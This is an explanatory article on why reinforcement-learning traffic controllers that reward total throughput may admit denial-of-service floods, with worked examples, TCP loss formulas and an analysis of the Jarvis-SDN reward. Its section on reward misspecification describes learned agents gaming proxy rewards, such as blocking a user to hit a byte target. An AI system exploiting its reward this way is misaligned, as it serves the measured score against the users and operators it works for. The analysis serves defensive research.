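# How learned traffic controllers that maximise throughput can help a denial-of-service flood, and how to prevent it

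## Background: floods, rate control and reinforcement learning

A flood is a denial-of-service attack that exhausts a server or a network link with a large volume of traffic. Legitimate and hostile traffic share the same links, so the network needs a way to set how much of each sender's traffic gets through. Researchers have proposed using a learned rate controller to set these limits. This is a program that improves through reinforcement learning, in which a formula scores each action and the program learns by trial and error to favour the actions that score highest. If the formula measures total traffic delivered, the controller may learn to let a flood through, because delivering attack traffic also raises its score.

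In 2021, Mudgerikar, Bertino and colleagues described this failure in *A Security-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Software Defined Networks* and proposed a remedy, Jarvis-SDN, which adds an attack score to the formula. Other remedies count only legitimate traffic, or set limits on the controller that its learning cannot change. Judging these remedies requires knowing how a flood does damage, what a controller can measure and change, and how it learns.

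### How a flood denies service

*Internet Denial-of-Service Considerations* (Handley and Rescorla, 2006) defines denial of service as an attack in which one or more machines "attempt to prevent the victim from doing useful work". The victim may be a server, a router, a link or a whole network. Some attacks exploit a software bug. The "ping of death", which became widely known in 1996, crashed many operating systems with one malformed message, and a patch was enough to stop it. A flood doesn't need a bug, because the attacker sends enough traffic to use up a link's capacity or a server's memory and processing time.

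In a flood on a link, packets, the small units in which networks carry data, arrive faster than the link can carry them. The device at the link's entrance holds the excess in a queue. Once the queue is full, the device discards new packets regardless of who sent them, so legitimate packets are lost along with the attacker's. A server can fail even when its link still has room. In a UDP flood, the attacker sends large numbers of packets to a machine's ports, the numbered entry points for its programs. The packets use the User Datagram Protocol, which doesn't require setting up a connection first. For each packet, the machine has to check whether any program is listening and send a reply, and this work takes up capacity that its real users need.

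CISA's *Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, distinguishes floods by the number of sources. A denial-of-service attack comes from one computer or a handful, and is called distributed when it comes from many, often a botnet, a group of compromised computers under one attacker's command. A distributed attacker can send far more traffic, and the defender no longer has a single address to block. The attacker may also forge the source addresses. For a controller that deals with senders one at a time, the number of sources matters as much as the volume. A flood of 100 megabits per second is easy to notice when it comes from one machine, but if a thousand machines share it equally, each sends only a tenth of a megabit per second, less than an ordinary video call.

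A flood of that size would be enough to overwhelm a server or website, according to Cloudflare (2026), a company that shields websites from attack. Its report on the first half of the year said that 100 gigabits per second, a thousand times more, would knock most unprotected data centres offline. Of the 18.2 million network-layer attacks that Cloudflare (2026) counted in the third quarter, 98% stayed under one gigabit per second and 96% ended in under ten minutes. UDP floods, excluding those bounced off other people's servers, rose from 14% to 31% of these attacks in one quarter. The figures cover only what Cloudflare's own network intercepted, and the company sells automatic protection. Still, a human operator probably could not respond to most attacks that last a few minutes, so some automatic control has to be in place beforehand.

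### Software-defined networks

In a conventional network, each switch or router decides for itself how to handle traffic. A software-defined network (SDN) moves those decisions into one central program, the controller, and the switches follow its rules. Each switch stores these rules as entries in a flow table. An entry matches packets by header fields, such as source address, destination address and protocol, and specifies what to do with them, such as forward or drop them. The switch also counts the packets and bytes that match each entry. The controller reads these counts and writes new rules, commonly through a standard protocol called OpenFlow.

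In the simplest sense, a flow is the packets passing between one source and one destination, but the definition is partly a matter of choice. Baker and Fairhurst (2015) list several alternatives in *IETF Recommendations Regarding Active Queue Management*, a guidance document from the body that sets the internet's technical standards. These range from a single connection between two programs to everything one household or business receives. Baker and Fairhurst consider defining a flow by its pair of hosts appropriate in many circumstances. Mudgerikar and colleagues simplify further and give every user one flow.

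Rate control in such a network runs in a loop. At a fixed interval (one second in Mudgerikar and colleagues' prototype), the controller reads the counters for each flow and chooses what fraction of that flow's packets to drop, and the system converts this choice into a bandwidth limit. They concede that dropping packets is a crude way to slow a sender down, and note that a switch could delay packets instead. Their controller uses counts because inspecting the contents of every packet at full line speed seems impractical as networks grow. This keeps the monitoring workload low, but the controller has information only about the traffic's size and direction, not its purpose.

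They name three settings where an operator might want an intelligent controller of this sort:

- In a data centre or cloud network, the controller sets a limit for each flow according to the capacity of the servers and the quality of service that users need.
- An internet or telecommunications provider accepts packets from its customers and routes them onward. Each customer's rate depends on the subscription contract and on the provider's aim of maximising throughput across the whole network.
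- In a 5G mobile network, the rate for a device depends on things like the quality of its radio channel and whether a computer near the edge of the network is processing its data.

The provider is the most relevant case here because its stated business goal includes maximum throughput even before anyone trains a controller.

### Throughput, goodput and traffic that does not slow down

Throughput is all the traffic that a network delivers per unit of time, whoever sent it. Legitimate goodput is the part that serves real users. (Engineers also use "goodput" to mean the data delivered, excluding retransmissions and packet headers.) When there is little attack traffic, throughput and legitimate goodput are nearly the same, and an operator can use either.

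A flood can raise a link's throughput while reducing its legitimate goodput. For example, if legitimate users send 40 megabits per second over a link that can carry 100, throughput and legitimate goodput are both 40. If an attacker then adds 160, the link receives 200 and drops half of it, without regard to the packets' source. Throughput rises to 100 megabits per second, but 80 of that is attack traffic and legitimate goodput falls to 20.

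In practice the users would do worse than that, because most of their traffic slows down when packets go missing. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries most ordinary web traffic, treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion. In its classic form, the sender raises its rate step by step while packets arrive and cuts it by about half after a loss. Van Jacobson began developing these rules in 1986, after the early internet had suffered congestion collapse. Baker and Fairhurst credit the rules with preventing a recurrence, and call a flow that behaves this way "responsive".

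UDP has no built-in congestion control. Eggert, Fairhurst and Shepherd (2017), in *UDP Usage Guidelines*, point out that on many platforms a program can send UDP packets as fast as the machine's network interface allows, which is often much faster than the path beyond it can carry. They ask developers to add congestion control to their programs. An attacker has no reason to comply, and a constant-rate UDP flood is unresponsive, meaning that it continues at full speed however many of its packets the network drops. Some legitimate flows are unresponsive too. Baker and Fairhurst give some voice and video streaming as examples, and they also describe a range of flows that slow down, but less than TCP would.

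When the two kinds of traffic share a link, the responsive kind loses capacity to the other. Suppose the legitimate senders in the example respond to heavy loss by cutting back from 40 megabits per second to 10, while the attacker still sends 160. The link now delivers about 6 megabits per second of legitimate traffic and 94 of attack traffic, so throughput is still 100. An operator who looked only at throughput would see a fully used link and no sign of a problem.

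The same control action therefore affects UDP and TCP flows differently. Dropping a tenth of a UDP flood removes only that tenth, but a TCP sender also slows down when its packets are dropped, so the user may lose much more than a tenth of their traffic over the next few seconds.

Legitimate goodput seems the better measure, but measuring it requires knowing which traffic is legitimate. An experimenter who has set up both the users and the attackers knows this, while an operator has to estimate it. Handley and Rescorla argue that no method can, even in principle, distinguish a sufficiently subtle attack from a flash crowd, a sudden rush of real visitors to a popular site. They add that subtle attacks usually take more resources to launch than crude ones, so a defence can be worth having even if it catches only the crude ones.

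### Reinforcement learning in a rate controller

Reinforcement learning has a small vocabulary, and the prototype of Mudgerikar and colleagues supplies an example of each term.

The *state* is the information the controller uses to make each decision. In their system, it consists of four numbers for each flow: the packets and bytes sent from user to server, and the packets and bytes sent from server to user. The *action* is the fraction of the flow to drop, in eleven steps from 0 (let everything pass) to 1 (block everything). After each action, the controller receives a *reward*, a number that the designer's reward function computes from the state and the action. A very simple reward function would return the number of bytes that got through. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training changes the policy, aiming to collect as much reward as possible over an *episode*,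 which in their system lasts one minute, with a decision every second.

Adding up reward over time is what separates this from picking the best-scoring action each second. An action changes what happens next, as with the TCP sender that slows down after a loss, and the controller has to take those later effects into account. Q-learning, the method that Mudgerikar and colleagues use, does so by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. After every step it corrects the estimate:

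Qₜ(s, a) = Qₜ₋₁(s, a) + α [ R(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ Qₜ₋₁(s′, a′) − Qₜ₋₁(s, a) ]

- Qₜ₋₁ is the estimate before the correction and Qₜ the estimate after it.
- R(s, a) is the reward that the controller has just received.
- s′ is the state that followed, and a′ stands for any action available there. The maximum picks out the best of them, going by current estimates.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future reward counts.
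- α, the learning rate, sets how far one new experience moves the estimate.

(Mudgerikar and colleagues print Qₜ inside the maximum. When the estimates sit in a simple table this makes no difference unless s′ is the same state as s, because each step changes only one entry.)

The square bracket holds the difference between the value implied by the latest step and the old estimate. Suppose the reward is kilobytes delivered and the old estimate for letting a certain flow pass is 500. The flow then delivers 100, and the best action in the next state has an estimate of 600. With γ at 0.95, the implied value is 100 + 0.95 × 600 = 670, which is 170 more than the old estimate. If α is 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of that difference, to 517. After many such updates, the policy shifts towards letting the flow pass.

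Mudgerikar and colleagues set γ to 0.95 when they trained the part of their system that recognises attacks. With one decision per second, a reward ten seconds away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away counts less than 5% as much. They set α to 0.001, so one second of traffic could change an estimate only slightly.

On a real network, packet and byte counts take too many values for a table with one entry per state, so a deep Q-network uses a neural network to compute the estimates instead. The controller also has to try actions that currently look bad, or it would never learn that some of them are good. In the same training run, every action was random at the start, and the share of random actions then shrank in steps, each multiplying it by 0.995. Random actions are harmless in a simulation, but on a live network they can drop real users' packets.

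The designer's intentions affect the update only through R. If R counts bytes regardless of who sent them, so does every estimate the controller builds from it. A reward function is misspecified if it gives high scores to behaviour its designer does not want, and the controller will learn that behaviour as readily as any other.

### Why engineers want learned controllers

Despite these hazards, Mudgerikar and colleagues favour learning over handwritten rules because rate control, routing, load balancing and the management of server resources affect one another in ways that can become very complex. Ordinary machine learning could in principle model these interactions, but it would need recordings that represent the full range of traffic, which are hard to gather because today's networks are so large and varied. Reinforcement learning needs no model of the network in advance, because the controller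 learns from the consequences of its own actions while it runs. The researchers also expect policies learned this way to carry over better to a new network. Earlier work had applied the method to routing, multimedia traffic and load balancing, one function at a time.

The argument is reasonable for throughput, which a switch can measure, but weaker for security, because a switch's counters don't show whether a flow was an attack. To teach their own controller to tell malicious traffic from benign, Mudgerikar and colleagues had to replay nearly 147,000 recorded episodes of traffic from a public dataset, each labelled as one or the other. They then tested the rate controller on an emulated network, with simulated users visiting one web server.

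Research on AI and floods has since concentrated on detecting attacks rather than on rate control. In the current version of their survey, *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI*, Apostu, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) cover articles from 2016 to 2026 and find that the largest group proposes detection algorithms. They found little work on using AI to stop an attack after detection, though they report a recent interest in having language models write firewall rules. They also warn that detection models often score 99% on the standard datasets while floods remain very effective in practice, which they attribute largely to models overfitting the datasets. The warning also applies to learned rate controllers whose reward depends on a detector to identify legitimate traffic.

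## Why maximising throughput can help an attacker

Mudgerikar and colleagues raise the problem in their introduction, where they warn that a policy for maximising throughput can "unknowingly facilitate the propagation" of a high-throughput denial-of-service attack. They give it as one of two examples of what goes wrong when a controller optimises a single function. In the other, maximising throughput lets some users take an unfair share of the bandwidth. The two are closely related, since a flood is an extreme case of one sender taking too much. The paper doesn't spell out the reasoning, but it appears to be this:

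1. The reward counts the bytes that the controller delivers.
2. A flood's bytes count the same as any others.
3. A flood offers a great many bytes.
4. So the learned policy has no reason to drop them.

Each step holds only under certain conditions, which are easier to see with some numbers.

### An example: a server that can take 8 Mbit/s

Suppose a server can take at most 8 megabits per second (Mbit/s). Three users send 1 Mbit/s each and an attacker sends 6, so the controller has to drop at least 1 of the 9 Mbit/s that arrive. The controller's reward is the number of megabits it delivers per second. For now, assume nobody sends more slowly when the controller drops their packets.

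| What the controller does | Flood delivered | User traffic delivered | Reward | Share of user traffic served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the whole flood, drops a third of user traffic | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 0.67 |
| Passes all user traffic, drops 20% of the flood | 4.8 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 1 |
| Blocks the flood | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1 |

The controller scores highest when it cuts user traffic to make room for the attacker's. Blocking the attack gives it by far the lowest score, even though doing so fully serves the users.

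The small gap between 8.0 and 7.8 arises partly because Mudgerikar and colleagues' controller drops traffic in steps of 10%. For this flood, each step is 0.6 Mbit/s, so dropping 10% leaves 8.4 Mbit/s of total traffic, which is too much, and dropping 20% leaves 7.8. The users' flows are smaller, so the controller can adjust them more finely. It can reach exactly 8 by dropping 30%, 30% and 40% of the three flows, or by blocking one user outright. If it could drop exactly a sixth of the flood, it would deliver 5 Mbit/s of attack traffic and all 3 of the users', which also scores 8.0. A reward that counts only bytes gives the same score whether or not the users suffer, so details like step size determine what happens to them. On a real network, where traffic varies from second to second, a controller might not learn to distinguish 7.8 from 8.0.

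The gap between 8.0 and 3.0 would remain even with finer steps, because blocking the flood gives up the 5 Mbit/s of capacity that the users leave idle. The example is therefore a strong reason to expect a throughput-maximising controller to admit most of a flood, but only a weak reason to expect it to cut users' traffic to do so.

The incentive to admit a flood also changes with the time of day. Admitting one raises the controller's score most when the network is quiet, which is also when the users have the most spare capacity. If the users sent 8 Mbit/s themselves, blocking the flood would not lower the score. The flood starts to harm users when their demand picks up again, because taking capacity back from the attacker does not raise the controller's reward.

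### How well the premises hold

Whether a reward counts delivered bytes depends on where the system measures them. The throughput part of Mudgerikar and colleagues' formula multiplies the bytes in each flow by the fraction that the controller lets through, so it counts bytes as they pass the switch, and some of those may never arrive. Floyd and Fall (1999), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, simulated a network where the point of measurement makes a large difference. Three TCP flows and one constant-rate UDP flow crossed a shared link and then separated towards two destinations. Floyd and Fall raised the UDP sender's rate from run to run, eventually beyond what the shared link could carry.

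When the UDP flow had a fast last link, the total delivered stayed close to the shared link's capacity in every run, even as the UDP flow took over the shared link and the TCP flows backed off. When Floyd and Fall cut the last link to 128 kilobits per second, about 9% of the shared link's capacity, the second router discarded most of the UDP packets after they had crossed the shared link and displaced TCP traffic there. The total delivered fell to a small fraction of the shared link's capacity. Floyd and Fall call this "congestion collapse from undelivered packets".

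A controller at the first router would score well in both cases if its reward counted bytes leaving that router. If the reward instead counted bytes arriving at the destination, the collapse would lower the score, and the controller could raise it by cutting the UDP flow. Measuring at the destination is therefore an easy improvement, but it doesn't help in the case with the fast last link, where the attacker's bytes arrive and count in full.

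The premise that all bytes count the same is the easiest to accept, since the controller has only packet and byte counts. To make some bytes count differently, the designer has to add something to the formula, such as the output of an attack detector.

A flood sends many bytes by definition, but not every denial-of-service attack does. Mudgerikar and colleagues tested their attack recogniser on recorded attacks that include SlowLoris and SlowHTTPTest, which tie up a web server by holding many connections open and sending very little on each. Admitting or blocking such an attack has almost no effect on the reward of a controller that counts bytes. A distributed flood can still raise the reward even if each flow is small, because the reward combines all the flows, and a thousand small ones can add as much as one large one.

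A learned policy is not always the one that would score best. Q-learning gives reliable estimates only for situations the controller has encountered. If the operator trained it on ordinary traffic, its response to a flood is extrapolated from busy legitimate flows, for which letting everything pass usually scored well. The controller would therefore probably admit the flood, but this is not guaranteed.

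A controller that keeps learning on the live network could learn during an attack that the flood raises its score, but it would have little time. Most attacks end within ten minutes, which allows at most 600 decisions at one per second. At the recogniser's learning rate of 0.001, 600 corrections to one entry in a simple table would close only about 45% of the gap between the old estimate and a fixed target. If the failure occurs, the controller therefore more likely learned the behaviour in training than during the attack.

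### Why dropping everyone's packets equally favours the flood

The example assumed that nobody reacts to lost packets. That is true of an attacker but not of users on TCP, and the difference matters most when the network drops the same fraction of every flow. A plain queue does roughly that when it overflows, and so does a controller that can't tell the flows apart.

Let p be the fraction of packets dropped. A constant-rate sender gets a fraction 1 − p of its packets through. *The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm*, by Mathis, Semke and colleagues, gives the standard estimate for TCP. A TCP sender's window is the maximum number of packets it can have in transit at once. In the classic rules, the window grows by one packet per round trip (the time for a packet to reach the receiver and its acknowledgement to return) and halves after a loss. If losses come at regular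 intervals, the window rises steadily from W/2 to a peak of W, drops back to W/2 and starts again.

Each cycle takes W/2 round trips, during which the average window is three quarters of W, so the sender transmits 3W²/8 packets. One packet in every 1/p goes missing, so a cycle must also contain 1/p packets. Setting the two equal gives W = √(8/(3p)), and dividing the data in a cycle by its duration gives the sender's rate:

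rate = (packet size ÷ round-trip time) × C/√p

The constant C is about 1.22 in this derivation. It is 0.93 if losses are random and the receiver acknowledges every second packet, as receivers commonly do.

A TCP flow's speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its drop rate, so when the drop rate rises from 1% to 4%, the flow loses half its speed. A constant-rate flood still gets 96% of its traffic through, down from 99%. In a test network built by Simpson and colleagues, who trained controllers to drop flood traffic, a 5% loss roughly halved the speed of TCP flows.

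We can apply the formula to the 8 Mbit/s server, assuming that the users' packets carry 1,460 bytes each and a round trip takes 100 milliseconds. If the network drops the same fraction of everyone's packets, the users slow down until the total fits, which happens at a drop rate of about 2.3%. Each user then gets about 0.71 Mbit/s, a loss of 29%, while the attacker still gets 5.86 of the 6 Mbit/s it sends through.

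The users' real figures could be worse. Mathis and colleagues found that the formula matched simulations well when losses stayed below about 1%. At higher rates, a sender often loses several packets in one round trip and may then have to wait for a timer to expire before it resumes. By 10% loss, these timeouts had a significant effect, and the simulated flows fell below the formula's prediction. The formula also assumes a long transfer with data always ready to send, so it is of little use for predicting a short visit to a web page.

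TCP has also changed since then. CUBIC is now the default on Linux, Windows and Apple systems, according to its current specification, the IETF's *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks*. CUBIC cuts its window by 30% after a loss instead of 50%, then grows it along a cubic curve. On fast, long connections, its average window is proportional to 1/p^¾. This falls more steeply than under the classic rule, so a fourfold increase in the drop rate p cuts its speed by about 65%. On slower or shorter connections, CUBIC behaves much as the classic rule predicts.

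BBR, an algorithm that Google uses widely, weakens the asymmetry. It estimates the path's capacity from recent measurements instead of slowing down at each loss. The IETF's draft specification, *BBR Congestion Control* (2024), describes its throughput under random losses as substantially higher than CUBIC's. According to a reply in *Question on the loss threshold*, a thread on the BBR developers' mailing list, BBR tolerates losses of up to 2%, a value chosen after tests on the public internet and Google's own networks. However, *When to use and when not to use BBR* (Cao, Jain and colleagues, 2019) found a "cliff point", a loss rate beyond which BBR's goodput drops abruptly.

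Mathis and Mahdavi, who co-authored the formula, predicted in *Deprecating The TCP Macroscopic Model* (2019) that BBR would soon make it obsolete. That hasn't happened yet. *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026) still describes CUBIC as the dominant algorithm on the internet, with BBR in wide use, including on google.com and YouTube, where servers send data to users. In the example, the users are the senders, and their machines are more likely to run CUBIC.

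A controller that can set a separate rate for each flow does not have to drop the same share of every flow's packets, and in this case the asymmetry partly protects the users. If the controller dropped about a third of each user's packets, the formula gives each user less than 0.2 Mbit/s. The total delivered would fall to about 6.6 Mbit/s, compared with 7.8 Mbit/s if it dropped only flood packets. A controller that learned how TCP reacts would therefore avoid spreading the loss across all the users. But it could still deliver 8.0 Mbit/s by blocking one user completely, because the other two would lose no packets and would not slow down. So a throughput reward might lead the controller to cut off a few users completely while serving most of them well.

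### What "amplify" means here

The controller can help the attacker by admitting more of the flood than another system would, or by giving the flood a larger share of the traffic that gets through. People sometimes call this amplifying the attack, which can mislead because the controller creates no packets. In the example, the attacker sends 6 Mbit/s, and no more than 6 Mbit/s ever reaches the server. Mudgerikar and colleagues' phrase, "facilitate the propagation", is more accurate.

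In network security, "amplification" usually refers to a reflection attack, which is different from what a learned rate controller does. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small requests to many innocent servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their replies to the victim. If each 60-byte request produces a 3,000-byte reply, the victim receives fifty times as much traffic as the attacker sent.

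How much a controller helps the attacker also depends on the alternative. In the 8 Mbit/s example there are at least three to consider:

- A plain queue that drops equally delivers 5.86 Mbit/s of attack traffic and 2.14 of user traffic, by the TCP estimate above. The highest-scoring controller in the table delivers 6 and 2, which is only slightly worse.
- A scheduler that gives each flow an equal claim on the link, and passes on whatever a flow doesn't need, delivers 5 Mbit/s of attack traffic and all 3 of the users'.
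- A defence that recognises the attack and blocks it delivers no attack traffic and all 3 of the users'.

A controller that maximises throughput harms the users as a group only slightly more than having no controller would, although the harm may fall on one person instead of all three. The users' main loss is the protection that a better controller would have given them.

The equal-share scheduler does surprisingly well even though it doesn't identify the attacker. Floyd and Fall tested a similar scheduler with three TCP flows and one UDP flow, and it held the UDP flow to roughly 25% of the shared link. But the method depends on the attacker having few flows. If the 6 Mbit/s came from 60 machines sending 0.1 Mbit/s each, each machine would be under its equal share. All 6 Mbit/s would get through, and the users would again divide the remaining 2 Mbit/s. Floyd and Fall found the same weakness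 when they replaced up to nine out of ten TCP flows with UDP flows bound for the slow last link. Congestion collapse then occurred with or without equal-share scheduling.

According to a summary of the project by Mudgerikar and colleagues, they aimed to keep suspicious flows from entering the network at the same rate as benign ones. This is a modest standard that only compares the share of each kind of traffic admitted. Even the policy that drops 20% of the flood and no user traffic would meet it.

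### Two objections

A reward penalty on the total load limits how much traffic the controller lets through, but not whose traffic it is. The penalty is still worth having. In the example, it keeps the controller from passing all 9 Mbit/s. Mudgerikar and colleagues' formula also penalises overload, but it compares the threshold with each flow separately. Every option in the table stays within 8 Mbit/s, so none incurs the penalty on total load and their ranking doesn't change. If the attacker sent 60 Mbit/s instead of 6, the penalty would force the controller to drop at least 55 of the 63 Mbit/s arriving, but the remaining 8 could all be attack traffic.

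A limit in bytes can also miss the overload, because some short requests make a server do a lot of work, for example by starting a long database search. Eight megabits per second of those requests may exhaust a server that easily handles ordinary requests at the same rate.

An attacker doesn't need to know that the network uses a learned controller, or how it works, though that knowledge might make an attack more efficient. An ordinary flood already has the two properties that matter, a large volume and no reaction to losses. The UDP sender in Floyd and Fall's simulation had no information about the routers and displaced the TCP flows just by continuing to send. Floyd and Fall were worried about the spread of ordinary programs without congestion control, not about attackers. A throughput reward would favour those programs over TCP users in the same way, so an operator could run into the problem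 even without an attack.

### What researchers have measured

Mudgerikar and colleagues offer their warning as motivation and do not test it. The closest they come is comparing versions of their own rate controller trained with different values of the security weight δ, the share of the reward that goes to the attack score, from 0 to 0.99. They plotted the controller's actions in malicious and benign episodes, averaged over 1,000 episodes. With higher weights, the controller protected better against malicious traffic but mistakenly dropped more benign traffic.

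When δ is 0, the attack score has no influence, so the controller resembles one that maximises throughput, except that half of its remaining reward comes from a fairness term based on users' service agreements. The text gives no figures for how much attack traffic got through and reports no run without a controller. The comparison suggests that an attack score changes the controller's behaviour in the intended direction, but it can't establish that a throughput reward made any flood worse.

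Floyd and Fall's simulation supports the claim that total throughput can stay near its maximum while one unresponsive sender displaces everyone else. The simulation did not include a learned controller, so we can only infer whether training would lead to this outcome.

Later work has tended to test defences instead. *Article published in the Journal of Network and Systems Management* (2025), an announcement from the French research project ANR GRIFIN, presents QoSentry, a controller that uses a variant of the deep Q-network to keep a software-defined network usable for legitimate users during several kinds of attack. The team tested it with emulated user behaviour. Such a test can measure how well a defence protects users, but not how much damage a throughput reward does by itself.

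A direct test would be to train two controllers that differ only in their reward and expose both to the same flood. One reward would count all bytes, and the other only bytes from legitimate users. The test would also need a run with a plain queue, because most of the traffic that users lose in the 8 Mbit/s example would be lost even without a controller.

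## Which reward functions cause the failure

Published reward functions for network controllers usually combine throughput with a penalty for overload, a minimum rate for each user, or deductions for delay and packet loss. None of these additions measures whether traffic is legitimate, but they lead to different behaviour during a flood. Some limit a single large attacker, while one, as printed, penalises the controller for blocking an attacker.

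### Reward misspecification

A designer who can't measure the true objective has to reward a measurable substitute, or proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified when the proxy doesn't rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. For a single decision, a proxy with inaccurate values can therefore be harmless, as long as the better outcome always scores higher.

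*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a "reward gap" as the proxy reward minus the true reward. If the operator wants to maximise legitimate goodput but uses throughput as the proxy, the gap equals the attack traffic delivered. The gap is zero when there is no attack, so a designer who tests only on ordinary traffic will find nothing wrong with the reward.

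In the 8 Mbit/s example, three users send 1 Mbit/s each and an attacker sends 6. Passing the whole flood at the users' expense scores higher than trimming it, although it serves the users worse. That pair of policies is enough to make the reward "hackable" in the sense Skalse and colleagues defined in 2022. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates it, a proxy is hackable if some policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward.

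Blocking the flood serves users exactly as well as trimming it, so legitimate goodput is the same either way. Throughput is higher with trimming because some attack traffic still gets through, so a controller that maximises throughput prefers to trim. This is a failure only if the operator has some further aim, such as keeping capacity free for when demand rises.

Hackability alone doesn't tell us whether training will produce a bad policy, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out, but experiments suggest that it often does. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a deep Q-network trained only on a proxy found two ways to exploit it without prompting. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine misspecified rewards in simulations of road traffic,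 pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell abruptly because the agent switched to a different kind of policy. The proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most cases, so measuring the correlation beforehand would have been falsely reassuring.

One of the road-traffic cases is close to the network problem. Pan and colleagues rewarded average speed instead of short commutes. Small neural networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which let the many cars already on the highway keep their speed but left the stopped car's passengers stuck. A throughput controller does much the same thing when it blocks one user so that the remaining flows fit the server exactly. The result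 also suggests that a better learner may not help. A weak controller might miss the difference between scores of 7.8 and 8.0 and so happen not to block anyone, while a stronger one would be more likely to find it.

Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards into three kinds, and each has a counterpart in rate control:

- *Misweighting* means that the reward contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions. An example would be a reward that includes an attack score but gives it too little weight.
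- *Ontological* misspecification means that a different quantity stands in for the concept, as when bytes delivered stand in for service to users.
- *Scope* misspecification means measuring over too narrow an area, for example counting bytes as they leave a switch when many of them never arrive.

An engineer can correct misweighting by adjusting numbers. The throughput reward is ontologically misspecified, so no adjustment will repair it without a new measurement. (Tampering with the reward signal, which Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, list among the attacks on learned controllers, is a separate problem. In a flood, the signal can be perfectly accurate and the formula still wrong.)

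### Total throughput

The simplest reward adds up the bytes that the controller lets through:

R = Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ) bᵢ

Here bᵢ is the number of bytes that arrive in flow i, and aᵢ is the fraction of them that the controller drops. This is the reward used in the 8 Mbit/s example, and it favours a flood whether one machine sends it or a thousand. The formula also has no limit on load, so if the controller counts bytes as they leave the switch, its best action is to drop nothing, whatever happens to the server.

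Designers still aim for total throughput. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-flow Routing in Heterogeneous Wireless Networks* (2025) seeks to maximise the sum of the rates of all routes, though its agent chooses paths and does not drop traffic. Because information about the other flows was hard to include, the agent's reward is the rate of the finished route, which is set by its slowest link.

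*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) rejects plain throughput as a reward because low throughput may only mean that demand is low. It instead rewards the share of demand that the network satisfies. This makes scores comparable between busy and quiet periods, but it wouldn't protect a rate controller from a flood, because the attacker's traffic also counts as demand. In the 8 Mbit/s example, blocking the flood satisfies 3 of 9 Mbit/s, or 33%, while filling the server satisfies 8 of 9, or 89%. Filling the server still scores higher because both throughputs are divided by the same demand.

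Dividing by demand could even hide some of the harm over time. TCP users send less when they lose packets, which lowers measured demand, so the satisfied share can look healthy even though their traffic has fallen.

Bista (2026), in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a reward based only on throughput can increase congestion, and that reward hacking in networks often looks like better performance. An invented example compares two policies for splitting a company's traffic between links. The throughput-greedy policy averages 115 Mbit/s, against 98 for the alternative. But its 95th-percentile delay for the most urgent traffic is 9.8 milliseconds, against 5.4, and it loses 0.7% of packets, against 0.2%. It breaks the service agreement, which the average throughput does not show. Bista recommends reporting results for each class of traffic and for the worst-served users. This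 would reveal that a user was blocked, provided the operator knows which users are real.

### Throughput with an overload penalty

The part of Jarvis-SDN's reward that deals with rate control, F₁, adds a limit on server load. As Mudgerikar and colleagues print it, with bᵢ for the bytes that user i sends to the server:

F₁ = the average over users of (1 − aᵢ) bᵢ, if SLT > (1 − aᵢ) bᵢ for every user i

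F₁ = −C₁ otherwise

SLT, the server load threshold, is redrawn for each interval from a normal distribution. The distribution's mean and spread were set by hand after observation of the simulated server and its benign flows. C₁ is a penalty larger than any throughput the environment allows.

The condition compares the threshold with each flow separately, not with their total. In the 8 Mbit/s example, with the threshold fixed at 8 for simplicity, even the attacker's 6 Mbit/s is below the limit. The controller therefore gets its best score by passing all 9 Mbit/s and overloading the server. Averaged over four flows, that score is 2.25, compared with 1.95 for trimming the flood to fit.

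A larger flood from one machine does trigger the penalty. If the attacker sends 60 Mbit/s, the controller has to drop 90% of it, because dropping 80% would leave 12 Mbit/s. The remaining 6 Mbit/s of attack traffic and the users' 3 Mbit/s again add up to 9 Mbit/s, so under F₁ as printed, the controller reduces a severe overload to a mild one.

The penalty does nothing against a distributed flood. Suppose 60 machines send 1 Mbit/s each, alongside the three users. The server receives 63 Mbit/s, nearly eight times what it can take, yet no single flow comes near the threshold. A controller that passes everything scores 1.0, the maximum, while one that cut the total to 8 Mbit/s would score about 0.13. In principle, the printed condition would let the 63 flows deliver almost 504 Mbit/s without a penalty.

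Mudgerikar and colleagues may well have meant to compare the threshold with the sum of the flows. They describe a positive reward when the "current load" is below the threshold and a penalty for "overloading the server", and both phrases fit the total better than a single flow. The notation is also unclear about whether one oversized flow removes the whole reward or only that flow's part of the average, but under either reading the load is never summed. The obvious fix is to change the condition to SLT > Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ) bᵢ.

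With that repair, the controller would have to cut the 63 Mbit/s to just under 8 Mbit/s, but the reward would not depend on which traffic it kept. If it chose among the flows at random, about an eighth of each user's traffic would get through on average.

A designer can also detect overload by its effects. In *Iroko* (Ruffy, Przystupa and Beschastnikh, 2018), a central controller sets the share of the maximum bandwidth that each machine in a data centre may use. The reward counts network utilisation and subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the queue length at the switches. A queue can build up whether the traffic comes from one sender or a thousand, so this penalty catches the distributed overload that F₁ misses, as long as the overload is on a link and not inside a server.

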